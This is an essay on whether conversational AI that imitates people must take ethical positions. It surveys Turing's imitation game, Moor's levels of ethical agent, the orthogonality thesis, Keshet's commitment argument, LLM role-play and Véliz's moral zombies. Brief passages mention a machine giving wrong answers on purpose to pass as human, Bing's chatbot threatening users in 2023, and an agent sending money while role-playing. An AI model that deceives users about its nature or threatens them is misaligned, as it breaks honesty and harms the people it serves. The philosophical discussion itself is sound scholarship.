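# Must AI That Imitates People Take Ethical Positions, and What Is Perceived Morality?

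## What imitation, ethical position and moral agent mean

Conversational AI systems produce text that resembles what a person would write, and their users ask them about right and wrong. Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that a system cannot talk like a person without taking ethical positions. Others hold that such a system has no positions of its own and is only skilled at using the words of people who do. A related dispute concerns perceived morality, which is the moral character, competence or agency that people attribute to a system, whether or not it has them. Much of the disagreement arises because writers use "imitate", "position" and "agent" in senses different enough to change the answer.

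### Turing's imitation game

The practice of judging a machine by how well its conversation passes for a person's goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. In the first version, an interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. *The Turing Test* (Proudfoot, 2024) describes the version most people now know, in which an interrogator converses by text with a human being and with a computer that pretends to be one.

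Because the players type their answers, the interrogator cannot judge them by their looks, voices or actions. Turing notes that the players may boast of their strength or heroism as much as they like, but the interrogator cannot demand a practical demonstration. A player can therefore claim to be honest or brave without having to prove it through action.

The interrogator may ask about "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". Turing's examples are a request for a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem. The player declines to write the sonnet, saying they could never write poetry. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, the player waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing later explains that a machine playing the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, since perfect accuracy would give it away. The standard is the answer a person would naturally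 give, whether or not it is correct.

None of Turing's sample questions is about morality, but the rules allow moral questions. Elsewhere, he includes "tell right from wrong" in a list of things that critics say no machine will ever do. He replies that the critics offer no support for such claims and are generalising from the crude machines they have seen. He then answers several items on the list separately, but not this one. In a later variant, the Moral Turing Test, judges compare a machine's moral answers or conduct with a human's.

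Current systems can win the general game. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants held five-minute conversations with a human and a machine at the same time, then said which was the human. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it 73% of the time. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1, which had the same instructions, 56% of the time, about as often as they picked the real person. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a similar test in Finland, where the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. The judges were right in 17 of the 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. Guessing would produce about the same result, although 36 games are too few to rule out a modest edge for the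 judges.

Most everyday imitation involves no such pretence. A commercial assistant can tell its users that it is an AI and still answer them much as a helpful acquaintance would. The imitation that matters for ethics is conduct, usually conversation, that resembles what a person would say or do in the same situation, whether or not it involves pretence.

### How a language model comes to talk like a person

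GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 are language models, programs that learn to predict text and can then converse and carry out tasks. Developers make them in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes a very large body of mostly human writing. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the piece that actually comes next a little more probable. After a huge number of these adjustments, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, including a letter to an advice column. But it may continue a question with another question, so it is not yet much of an assistant. In the second stage, post-training, developers shape how the model behaves towards users. They train it on examples of good replies, and on scores that people or other programs give its replies, so that the kinds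 of reply that score well become more likely. Developers now look to this stage for a growing share of their improvements, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on an international scientific assessment. When someone uses the finished model, software picks each piece of the reply from the model's probabilities, usually with some randomness, so the same question can receive different answers.

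Turing had described something similar. He proposed building a simple "child machine" instead of programming an adult mind, and educating it partly through reward signals, which make whatever came just before them more likely to recur. He added that this definition of reward does not assume that the machine has feelings, and that the teacher would often know little about what was happening inside it. But his child machine would start out nearly blank, whereas a language model has already been trained on a great deal of human advice, blame and excuses before post-training begins.

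### Three senses of "ethical position"

Suppose a user writes to such a system, "My brother wants me to tell his wife he was at my house last night. Should I?" The user hasn't said where the brother was, and the answer depends heavily on that.

Suppose also that the reply advises against it. The system has then produced an expressed position, which is an output that favours one answer to a moral question. Actions can also express a position. If the system had access to the user's phone and sent the wife a message confirming the brother's story, that act would favour an answer without mentioning ethics. A single output is enough, however its source works. A fortune cookie containing the words "Honesty is the best policy" expresses a position in this sense.

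A settled disposition is a tendency to favour the same answer across cases, wordings and users. To look for one, a researcher would put the brother's request to the system many times, in formal and casual English, with a sister in place of the brother, and from users who sound anxious or bored. These variations must make no moral difference. If the user adds that the brother really did spend the evening there, a changed answer is not a sign of inconsistency, because a steady concern for honesty would produce that change.

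*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on why people treat AI as human-like, cites findings that the value preferences in models' outputs can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt and that models' responses may be inconsistent from one moral case to another. It also discusses the suggestion that a model can generate answers from many incompatible moral perspectives and has no stable standpoint among them. These findings count against broad claims that models are steady, but a model could still be steady about lies between spouses and erratic about euthanasia. Whether a model has a disposition therefore probably has to be settled separately for each model and topic.

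A commitment, by contrast, is a position that its holder regards as its own and that others can ask it to answer for. Suppose the user had asked a friend the question, followed the friend's advice, and come back a week later because it had gone badly. The friend might defend the advice, or admit that it was a mistake and apologise. Either response treats the advice as the friend's own. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, holds that moral responsibility requires agency that involves such commitments, and that a language model's outputs are not "owned as commitments". *Artificial Persons* (2026) is more open in principle to the possibility of AI having them. It does not treat a bare model as a candidate for personhood, but it describes surrounding software that might supply what the model lacks, listing "continuity of commitments" and "stable dispositions" as separate items.

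Expressing a position, having a commitment and having a disposition are rightly kept separate, because one can be present without the others. Someone can be sincerely committed to honesty but have little disposition towards it, and so lie whenever the truth is awkward. A spam filter that blocks every message containing a certain phrase has a settled disposition but no commitment to anything. An actor who delivers a speech against lying has expressed a position but, as far as the audience can tell, may have neither the commitment nor the disposition.

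Disputes about whether AI systems "take ethical positions" often depend on which of these senses the speaker means. One person says the chatbot took a side in its reply about the brother, and another objects that chatbots have no views, though they may agree about every fact in the case. Keshet, for instance, grants that language models produce coherent outputs that others can evaluate by moral standards, but denies that the model owns those outputs as commitments or that reasons guide them. Anyone who infers commitments from outputs needs a further premise, as does anyone who infers from a lack of commitment that a system's answers are neutral.

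### Moor's four levels of ethical agent

The word "agent" has a similar range of meanings. In 2006, the philosopher James Moor proposed a widely used classification of them. He writes "ethical agent" where many others write "moral agent", and he applies it to much more than beings like us.

Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, starts with ethical-impact agents, whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. His example is the robotic camel jockey in Qatar, which reduces the need for slave boys to ride the camels. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations, typically safety or security, built into their design. One example is an aircraft device that warns the pilot when the ground is too near. It does the right thing in that fixed situation but cannot consider any other. Explicit ethical agents can identify ethical information in a variety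 of situations, work out what to do and resolve conflicts between principles. Moor had to take his example from fiction, using Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act. Full ethical agents also make ethical judgements across many situations and can often justify them, but they have other features we usually attribute to ourselves, such as consciousness, intentionality (having mental states that are about something) and free will. The standard example is a normal adult human.

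In Moor's scheme, a single machine can belong to more than one level, and the difference between implicit and explicit agents may be one of degree. He thought research should aim for explicit agents, because they are sophisticated enough to be interesting but not so sophisticated that they might never exist. Since they would not be full agents, he proposed holding them only causally responsible for their actions and repairing them when they malfunctioned.

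Where a language model falls on this scale depends on how one defines an explicit agent. In one summary, Moor requires such an agent to have general principles of conduct, or at least to "act as if it had" them. A chatbot that weighs loyalty to a brother against honesty towards his wife could plausibly meet that requirement. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attempts to build ethical machines, restates the level more strictly, as one where normative premises can be found directly in the machine's programming or reasoning process. Programmers don't write a language model's moral premises into its code. Many models generate intermediate text before answering, and the premises may appear there, but Freire and colleagues caution that this text may not faithfully describe the computation that produced the answer.

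A more basic complaint is that Moor never defines an agent. Tolmeijer and colleagues doubt whether an autopilot is one. They turn to the philosopher Kenneth Himma, who holds that an agent must be capable of intentional mental states that lead to action. On his account, a moral agent must also be able to choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules correctly in the standard cases. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, goes further and argues that Moor's weaker agents are not agents at all. On that view, the camel jockey and the warning device are equipment with morally important effects. The scale is still useful for describing how much a machine does, provided nobody treats a place on it as proof of moral agency in the stricter sense, meaning the ability to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for its actions.

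### Agents, patients and perceived morality

A moral agent is one who can do wrong, and a moral patient is one who can be wronged or whose interests count morally. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2011) describes agents as the possible senders of moral action and patients as its possible receivers. In the brother's case, the user is an agent because the user is responsible for choosing whether to lie, and the wife is a patient because a lie would wrong her. Like adults generally, both are agents and patients at once.

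Some beings can be wronged but cannot wrong others. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of simple animals that can feel pain but cannot make justified choices. An agent that nobody could wrong is harder to picture. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* compares it to Aristotle's God, who affects the world but is not affected by it.

Many philosophers base moral patienthood on phenomenal consciousness (having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the being in question) or on sentience, the capacity for pleasure and pain. On those accounts, a machine that could act for moral reasons without any experience might be a moral agent but not a moral patient. Whether anything could fit that description is disputed. *Artificial Persons* maintains that an artificial person need be neither conscious nor sentient, and it treats the capacities that make something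 a person as a basis for moral status separate from sentience.

Perceived morality is a fact about the observer. If the user reads the reply about the brother and thinks the system wise and decent, a researcher can establish that by asking. The user may also perceive the system as a moral patient and apologise for dragging it into a family quarrel. Neither reaction shows that the system is a moral agent or patient, and a user's seeing only a machine does not show that it isn't. Freire and colleagues recall a classic experiment in which people watched an animation of moving triangles and circles and described pursuit, conflict and fear. The viewers had these impressions even though the shapes were only moving. Freire and colleagues apply the same caution to studies in which participants gave language models' answers in morally charged situations more credit than human ones. Those results show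 how people evaluate text, not whether whatever produced it has moral understanding.

Some philosophers would not separate the two so sharply. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* describes a "relational turn", which suggests that if we already relate to robots as though they had rights, it might be better to stop asking whether they really have them. We still need the distinction to explain which question this proposal would have us drop.

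## The argument that imitating people forces ethical positions

The chatbot expresses an ethical position when it advises its user not to cover for the brother, but one example doesn't show that an AI that imitates people has to express such positions. The argument for that broader claim follows.

1. Human conduct, and conversation above all, is full of moral judgement. People advise, blame and excuse one another, make promises, and leave things unsaid out of tact.
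2. In open conversation, where the other party chooses the subject, a system that imitates people will therefore meet many occasions on which a person would make a moral judgement.
3. On those occasions it either produces a judgement or conspicuously fails to, and if it fails it is no longer imitating a person.
4. To produce such a judgement is to take an expressed position, whatever goes on inside the system.

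Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that a system which successfully imitates people across open conversation expresses ethical positions. It does not show that the system has settled dispositions or commitments.

### Conceptual and practical necessity

The "must" in this argument can be conceptual or practical. Conceptual necessity comes from what words mean. In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, Kornai (2014) borrows Thomas Aquinas's example that not even God could create a mountain without a valley, because a mountain is by definition higher than the land around it. If the argument's premises hold, a machine that talks like a person on every subject but never favours an answer to a moral question is impossible in the same way. Practical necessity is weaker. It means that developers who use present methods and want a product people will use end up with a system that expresses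 ethical positions, although some other method might avoid this.

The conceptual version is hard to fault, but developers can easily avoid its conclusion by imitating people less. A company could sell an assistant that answered every moral question with the same fixed sentence. This would not be a counterexample, because the assistant would not be imitating a person in that respect. The case that actual products must take ethical positions therefore rests mostly on the practical version, which depends on how developers make language models.

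Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, defends a similar argument. A language model gives "Killing innocent people is" a far higher probability of continuing with "morally wrong" than with "a type of motor sport". Writers mostly write what their readers will find acceptable, so these probabilities reflect the writers' values as well as their knowledge, and nobody has to add a moral component. Heylighen also explains why developers could not simply remove the values. If an answer is 500 words long and each word comes from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10^2000 possible answers, too many for any computer to score against a goal. A model avoids this problem by choosing only among plausible continuations, and on his account a continuation's plausibility depends on whether it is decent and useful as well as correct.

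Heylighen concludes that language models give ethical answers by default, which is more than this reasoning supports. Human writing also includes propaganda, instructions for fraud and the speeches of fictional villains, and the probable continuation of a villain's speech is also unethical. He notes that a model's answers to different prompts may seem to imply inconsistent values. But the argument that imitating people forces a model to take ethical positions does not depend on the answers being good, because a model that completed his sentence with "sometimes justified" would have expressed a position too.

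### How well the premises hold up

The claim that human conduct is full of moral judgement rests more on familiarity than on measurement. Heylighen's definition of a value would make the claim trivially true, since he counts any systematic preference, including a shopper's preference for a lower price. Conversations that are not explicitly about ethics support it better. One user wants help with a eulogy for a father who drank. Another wants to cancel dinner with a friend by pretending to be ill. A third asks for a summary of a family quarrel, and the summary can say that the husband lied or that he "didn't mention it". Each reply will probably favour some view of what people owe one another, even if it never uses the word "ought".

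Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* comes close to making it true by definition that an AI that imitates people must take ethical positions. His human-level AI can do anything an average person can do over the internet, and one of his examples is debating the proper role of religion in politics. Many other conversations, such as those about bus times or spreadsheet formulas, involve no moral judgement. This barely weakens the argument, which requires only that moral questions keep coming up, and users who can choose the subject will keep raising them.

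It is less clear that a system which withholds judgement conspicuously fails to imitate people, since people often withhold judgement too. Turing's imagined player declines to write a sonnet, and the refusal sounds human. So does "I'd rather not get between you and your brother." If someone answered every such question that way for years, their friends would find it odd, but they may not notice anything odd in a single reply. A system could therefore probably get through a five-minute game without favouring any side, by refusing to answer or by giving a balanced survey of opinion, though some people deny that these are ways of not taking sides.

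The last premise treats producing a judgement as taking an expressed position. Someone might reply that the system only reports what people think. Researchers gave this kind of answer about Delphi, a model they trained on people's written moral judgements of short descriptions of situations. Their paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), distinguishes "people think abandoning babies is bad", a fact about moral beliefs, from "abandoning babies is bad", a statement about how one should behave. The distinction is sound, but a system that imitates ordinary talk can't rely on it for long, because people mostly talk in the second way. A friend who hears about the brother says "don't" rather than reporting what most people think. A system that replies in the same way favours an answer, even if its designers meant the reply only as a record of opinion. Role-play, however, does raise a doubt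 about whose position the words express.

### Chess programs, translators and bridges

Imitating one part of human intelligence need not involve any of this. Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, describe how a chess program could learn by copying the moves of good players and avoiding those of bad ones. It would not need to know the object of the game or be able to tell a win from a loss. This program imitates people, but a bishop move answers no moral question, so the argument does not apply to it. (A parent who plays a six-year-old may lose on purpose. A program that copied that would be a harder case.)

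Whether a system must take ethical positions depends on whether the conduct it copies includes moral judgement, not on how narrow the system is. Génova and colleagues also describe a system that learns to mark school essays from teachers' comparisons of one essay with another. They point out that the same technique could be applied to pairs of actions if experts said which was more ethical. A system that did only this would be as narrow as the chess program, yet every output would express a moral position.

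The argument applies to translation programs only occasionally. They translate promises, insults and sermons, but the judgements in these belong to the original author, and an accurate translation of a racist speech does not endorse it. Still, languages do not match word for word, so the translator has to make some choices, and these can express a position. For the English word "suicide", German has *Selbstmord* (literally "self-murder"), *Freitod* ("free death") and the clinical *Suizid*. The clinical word is usually safe, but it may sound cold in a letter of condolence, and either of the others suggests a view of what the dead person did.

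Some philosophers of technology would object that even the chess program is not neutral, because technology can have values built into it. In a 1980 essay, the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that artefacts can have politics. His most famous example was a set of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. He said they kept out buses, and with them the poor and black New Yorkers who depended on buses, though later writers have disputed the story. The philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes proposed a more exact test, under which an artefact embodies a value if its designers meant it to serve that value and the design is suited to doing so. A sea dike embodies safety because engineers build it to protect people and it does, but accidental effects do not count. Others do not require intent. Génova and colleagues recall that in 1987 Mitchell Waldrop urged researchers to consider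 the values that intelligent machines would embody, whether or not their programmers had intended them.

Whichever test is used, embodying a value is different from expressing a position. A dike protects a town without advising anybody, and a chess program built to play well embodies, at most, the value of playing well. The claim that technology embodies values therefore applies to far more things than the argument from imitation does, but it shows less about each of them and gives no reason to expect that a machine will tell a user whether to lie for a brother.

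### Why intelligence is a separate matter

A chess program can also be very good at chess without resembling a person in any other way. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, quote Armstrong asking how strong such a program would have to become before it started feeding the hungry. Armstrong is defending the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) introduced in *The Superintelligent Will*. According to this thesis, an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal (something it ultimately aims for).

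Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis. By intelligence he means only effectiveness at achieving goals in varied situations. He leaves out goals too complicated for an agent to work with, and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, since an agent that wanted to be less effective would not stay effective for long. He argues that anyone who denies the thesis for the remaining goals must believe there is some goal that no efficient system could have, even if a highly motivated society spent a million years trying to build a system with that goal. He also points to the variety of human goals, citing saints, serial killers and firefighters. He admits that his arguments do not prove the thesis for systems people could actually build.

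The opposing view is that rational agents converge on morality. In an ambitious version of this view, the philosopher Alan Gewirth tried in 1978 to derive a moral principle from the fact that agents act for purposes. He argued that an agent who acts for a purpose regards that purpose as good by the agent's own standards. Nobody can pursue purposes without some freedom and well-being, so the agent must regard these as necessary goods. Gewirth then argues that the agent must claim a right to them. Because this claim rests only on being an agent with purposes, the agent must grant the same right to every other such agent. He concludes with the Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires agents to respect the freedom and well-being of others as well as their own.

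Kornai applied this to AI. He hoped that a formally verified version would constrain any reasoning machine, just as geometry prevents any machine from squaring the circle. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) then encoded Gewirth's argument for a computer proof assistant, and *Safety without alignment* (2023) holds that the principle binds any human or artificial general intelligence if we accept the argument. A computer can check that the conclusion follows from the encoded premises, but not that an agent has to accept those premises. The step from needing freedom to having a right to it looks especially weak, because an agent could badly want its freedom without thinking that anyone owed it that freedom. Kornai quotes a critic who complains that Gewirth turns wickedness into "a kind of intellectual incompetence", and replies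 that this may be exactly right. But he concedes that people live comfortably with contradictions, and that an AI might not recognise human beings as agents of the relevant kind.

Myers and Everett connect Gewirth's principle with another convergence argument, by the AI researcher Mark Waser. But Waser's restatement of that argument in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self* (2014) is about cooperation. He argues that any intelligence with enough foresight will realise that ignoring others works only briefly, before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". Critics replied that a sufficiently powerful AI need not fear retaliation. Waser answers that many diverse agents do better than a single immense one, so sociability wins eventually. He accepts that a badly designed AI could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem, and he thinks that moral sense, not rationality,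 restrains human beings.

Neither view settles what a system will do if its developers train it on human conduct. The orthogonality thesis concerns which agents are possible, and language models come from a small part of that range. Armstrong likewise thinks that designers of real AI will probably aim at a narrow set of goals, and that human goals are the easiest for them to understand and try to build in. Heylighen therefore goes too far in treating language models as an exception to the thesis. Even if these models learn values and knowledge together, that doesn't show that nobody could build a clever system with alien goals.

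The thesis is also about a system's goals, whereas the positions it expresses are outputs. A con artist with appalling goals can give sound moral advice. In *Ethics and Intelligent Systems*, Drozdek (2017) wants intelligent machines to be amoral tools, with reason but no conscience or feelings, but he thinks a machine companion could feign empathy well enough, much as a blind person can converse about colours. Suppose a widower asks this companion whether he was wrong to sell the family house. If it answers as a sympathetic person would, its reply will very likely favour one side, even though the machine is as amoral as Drozdek wants.

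Convergence does not support the argument either. Gewirth's principle concerns what a consistent agent must accept, but Kornai acknowledges that people tend to disregard it, and a faithful imitator would do the same. If a model did reliably respect people's freedom and well-being, its training would be a more obvious explanation than Gewirth's proof. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable current models tend to match human moral intuitions more closely. They attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, since equally capable models without that training do not match them as well.

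### The objection that copying yields only customs

Génova and colleagues accept that machines can copy moral verdicts but deny that this is ethics, which they say "is not an imitation game". Their main example is the Moral Machine, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that collected 40 million responses from the public about whom a driverless car should kill when it cannot spare everyone. A system that learned from these responses would reproduce what people happen to approve of, including any bias most of them share. The researchers could exclude sadists from the sample, but they would then be applying a moral standard that did not come from the survey. Génova and colleagues add that parents would be outraged if a school taught ethics by telling children to imitate the majority. They argue that the moral difference between two actions depends on how reasonable and well-meant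 each is, regardless of how many people do it.

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) similarly argues that even if many people find bluffing acceptable, it does not follow that bluffing is acceptable. Adding the premise that machines ought to reflect observed human values would close the gap, but people often behave in ways that no machine should copy. If trainers filter out the bad behaviour, the machine learns the trainers' own norms. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) applies the objection to Delphi, arguing that even a good model of this kind could only mimic the population that supplied its data. The Delphi paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, concedes part of this, citing smoking in enclosed spaces as a harmful custom that was once normal in much of the world. It also uses the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a standard from outside the data, to evaluate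 what the model has learned.

The necessity argument's conclusion is only that imitators take ethical positions, whether or not those positions are right, so this objection doesn't refute it. "You always cover for family" is a position even if its only basis is custom. The objection does count against the stronger claim that imitation could give a machine good ethics.

The best reply for the bolder claim is that people also argue against custom. They campaign against practices their neighbours accept, apologise for things everyone used to do, and tell their children that "everybody does it" is no excuse. The Moral Machine recorded people's choices between two outcomes but not their reasons, so a system could learn from it only which outcomes people prefer. A language model's training text also includes people's arguments, and a system that never criticised the majority would imitate human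 conversation poorly.

This reply only partly succeeds. People criticize good customs as well as bad ones, and how often a criticism appears in the training text does not show whether it is right. Developers can reward the better criticisms, but they need a standard for choosing them. Génova and colleagues observe that a moral theory is always at least implicit in how people judge and reward behaviour. They also want moral education to give people their own conscience and critical sense, and a system could repeat a reformer's arguments without having either.

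## The argument that an imitator has no position of its own

Many philosophers accept that a system that talks like a person expresses ethical positions, but deny that it holds any. On their view, people can judge the advice about the brother right or wrong, but whoever designed, deployed or used the system must answer for it, because the system cannot. They disagree about what the system lacks, which matters because later systems might acquire some of the missing things.

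### Keshet's argument from commitment

Keshet gives the most explicit recent version of the argument, in five steps.

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent whose acts express commitments.
2. Such agency requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take one's acts as one's own.
3. Agency of this kind is what free will amounts to, in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack both intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take their acts as their own.
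5. Language models are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

The first step is to distinguish acts from mere events. Someone who deliberately deceives a friend shows a commitment to a course of action, however bad, and the friend can demand an explanation. Hurting a friend during an epileptic seizure shows no such commitment.

In the second step, Keshet distinguishes two kinds of intentionality. A person who looks into a yard and thinks "There is a dog in the yard" has intrinsic intentionality, because the thought is about the dog and means something to the person. A thermometer reading of 22°C also seems to be about something, but only because people designed the device and know how to read it, so its intentionality is derived. The person is mistaken if there is no dog, whereas a thermometer that reads 22°C in a 15°C room is broken rather than mistaken. Keshet holds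 that a language model's sentences, like the thermometer's reading, have only derived intentionality. He adds that someone who intends to keep a promise understands what keeping it would involve, and can later recognise a failure to keep it as their own.

The third step is to distinguish the variation in a language model's answers from making up one's mind, which it slightly resembles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reply about the brother could begin with "No" (probability 0.7), "Yes" (0.2) or "Maybe" (0.1). Software that always takes the most probable word will begin every reply with "No". Software that draws at random in proportion to the probabilities will tell one user in five "Yes". If it draws from only the two most probable words, the share of "Yes" rises to 0.2/0.9, or about 22%. An engineer can switch between these methods by changing a setting, and nobody would think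 that the change had given the system free will or taken it away. For Keshet, free will consists in acting for reasons and owning what one does, which randomness does not provide.

He is right about that, but the point shows less than it may seem to. The random draw happens only after the model has computed a probability of 0.7 for "No", and if anything in the system resembles weighing loyalty against honesty, it happens during that computation. The argument therefore depends mostly on its fourth step.

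### Whether "only statistics" proves too much

Keshet supports the fourth step by describing how language models work. Training teaches them statistical regularities in language, and nothing in the training objective refers to meaning or truth. He draws on the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man answering messages in Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding a word, and on Stevan Harnad, who asked how symbols could mean anything to a system that only connects them to other symbols. Many models now process images and sound too, but Keshet replies that their output is still mostly text and that they often hallucinate. He treats reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps or compare several candidate answers, as an extension of the same statistical process. They select an answer by its likelihood, its consistency or an outside score, without recognising anything as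 a reason.

An appendix answers four objections. The first comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Keshet accepts that this can be useful but denies that it shows the beliefs mean anything to the system. The second is functionalism, which holds that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, in a brain or in anything else. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. This is a good answer to someone who looks only at behaviour, but most functionalists also care about a system's internal organisation, and his reply to them mostly restates the conclusion they reject.

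The third objection appeals to compatibilism, the view that an act can be free even if earlier events fully caused it, provided the agent responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this account of freedom but says that language models don't meet its condition. The last objection is that models produce sophisticated moral arguments. Keshet replies that a model may assert that one ought to keep promises and later justify breaking them, with no capacity to reconcile the two claims or treat either as authoritative. But people also contradict themselves in this way, and a chatbot shown both answers can often reconcile them sensibly. Keshet could say that the reconciliation would not bind the system either, but then the promises example would no longer support his argument.

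The argument describes an imitator's mechanism, but people can be described in a similar way. A neuroscientist could in principle describe a woman's refusal to lie entirely in terms of cells signalling to one another, none of which understands honesty. Even Johnson (2006), who denies in *Computer systems* that computers can be moral agents, grants that human internal states can be thought of as brain states. Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, so he can't infer its absence from a complete physical or mathematical account of the system. Nor does the training objective settle whether an imitator has a position of its own. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, and it still produced animals that care about truth and goodness.

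Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. He says that models do not sample from their own outputs during training. That is true of pretraining, but post-training often does sample a model's own replies and score them, and the scores may depend on whether the replies are correct or decent. "Statistical regularities in language use" is a poor description of what a model learns from those scores. None of this shows that a language model has commitments, but to show that it lacks them, Keshet would need to explain what makes a person's states meaningful to that person and why nothing in the model could do the same for its states.

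### Role-play and the game of twenty questions

Another reason to deny that the system has its own position is that there may be no single speaker to hold one. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a character. Before the user types anything, software gives the model a hidden text that introduces a conversation, describes one of the participants (a helpful assistant, say) and often includes sample dialogue. The model continues this text as it would continue the script of a play, and if it has learned well, it produces the sort of thing that such a character would say. The user's messages then become part of the script and can turn the character into someone else.

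The comparison with an actor is not quite right, because an actor usually knows the part in advance. Shanahan and colleagues explain the difference with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A person who plays fairly chooses an object at the start and sticks to it, but a chatbot can play without choosing one, by generating each answer to fit the earlier ones. The range of possible objects shrinks as the game proceeds, and if the user gives up, the chatbot names one that fits. If the user then regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which could not happen if it had settled on one at the start.

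Shanahan and colleagues think that characters work the same way. At any moment, many possible characters are consistent with the conversation so far, and each new sentence rules some of them out. They distinguish these characters from the simulator (the model and the software that runs it), which they say has no beliefs or goals of its own. On their account, Microsoft's Bing chatbot was playing familiar parts from fiction when it threatened users and declared its love for one of them in 2023. Some people thought they were seeing what the chatbot was really like, but on this account it had no authentic voice underneath the parts it played.

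One limit of the account is that it concerns base models, which have had no post-training. The paper says it is unclear how well the account holds after that stage. It also notes that a chatbot could write the object down in a hidden monologue before the game begins. Many current models do generate such text, so a chatbot can now play the game much as a person does.

Another part of the same paper suggests a way to tell when a position is less fluid than the secret object. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. When asked who the world champions are, it names France. If the user regenerates the answer many times, it will change little, because the outdated information is part of the model, whereas an answer the model is making up will vary widely. In the brother's case, if fifty regenerated replies all advise against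 lying, the advice is more like the answer "France" than like the secret object. Repeating one prompt is a weak test of a settled disposition, which must also hold across wordings and users. Even a chatbot that passed these stronger tests could still be playing a role.

It is harder to say whether it would then be *only* a role. The phrase normally contrasts a part with the performer's own views, as when an actor who plays a bigot doesn't share the character's opinions. Shanahan and colleagues deny that the simulator has any views of its own, so if a company's assistant gives the same moral advice in every deployment, it has no truer opinion that differs from the advice. Calling the disposition "only a role" then means that it came from a role and that other people can replace it, but doesn't make it less real. The difference may matter little to anyone affected by the system's conduct. Shanahan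 and colleagues remark that a user who has sent real money to a real bank account will take little comfort from learning that the agent responsible was role-playing.

Playing a role consistently still doesn't make it a commitment. A civil servant may spend forty years defending policies she privately thinks are foolish. The role is hers in the sense that she accepted it, can resign from it and may later have to explain why she didn't. A chatbot could play its character just as consistently even if none of this were true of it.

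### Moral zombies

The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that the system lacks feeling. Philosophers of mind use "zombie" for an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) imagines such beings giving to charity, betraying their friends and apologising, all without empathy or guilt. She argues that they could not be moral agents, and that algorithms resemble them in the tasks where algorithms replace human judgement.

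Véliz argues that having moral reasons to act depends on being able to feel. Imagine a robot that sees a woman struggling with her groceries and offers to carry them. Véliz says the strain on the woman's arms is not a reason for the robot, which is following an instruction and has no desires or any idea what aching arms feel like. If someone asks a moral zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves, it is doubtful that her pain was its reason for moving. Following David Hume, Véliz holds that belief alone does not move anyone to act morally. For a system that feels nothing, values can be no more than "items on a list", perhaps with numerical weights. She merges the top two levels of Moor's scale because she thinks only a sentient being could identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately.

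Imitating people does not disqualify a machine from being a moral agent. In Véliz's view, a person who distrusts her own deepest convictions and copies other people instead is less admirable, but still a moral agent. If Véliz is right, a chatbot that had feelings could copy all its opinions from others and still be responsible for acting on them.

She rejects the suggestion that acting like a moral agent is enough, because programmed rules can only be proxies for moral reasons. A robot instructed not to make people cry would make the wrong choice about vaccinating children, and adding an exception for vaccines would not prepare it for the next unforeseen case. This is a stronger objection to hand-written rules than to language models, which can usually handle the vaccine case without anyone having listed it. She also rejects the suggestion that algorithms need only more intelligence, replying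 that psychopaths can be highly intelligent, and can report what others think is right and wrong, without appreciating morality themselves. Finally, she warns that blaming algorithms lets their makers escape blame, which is a good reason for caution but not evidence about whether algorithms are moral agents.

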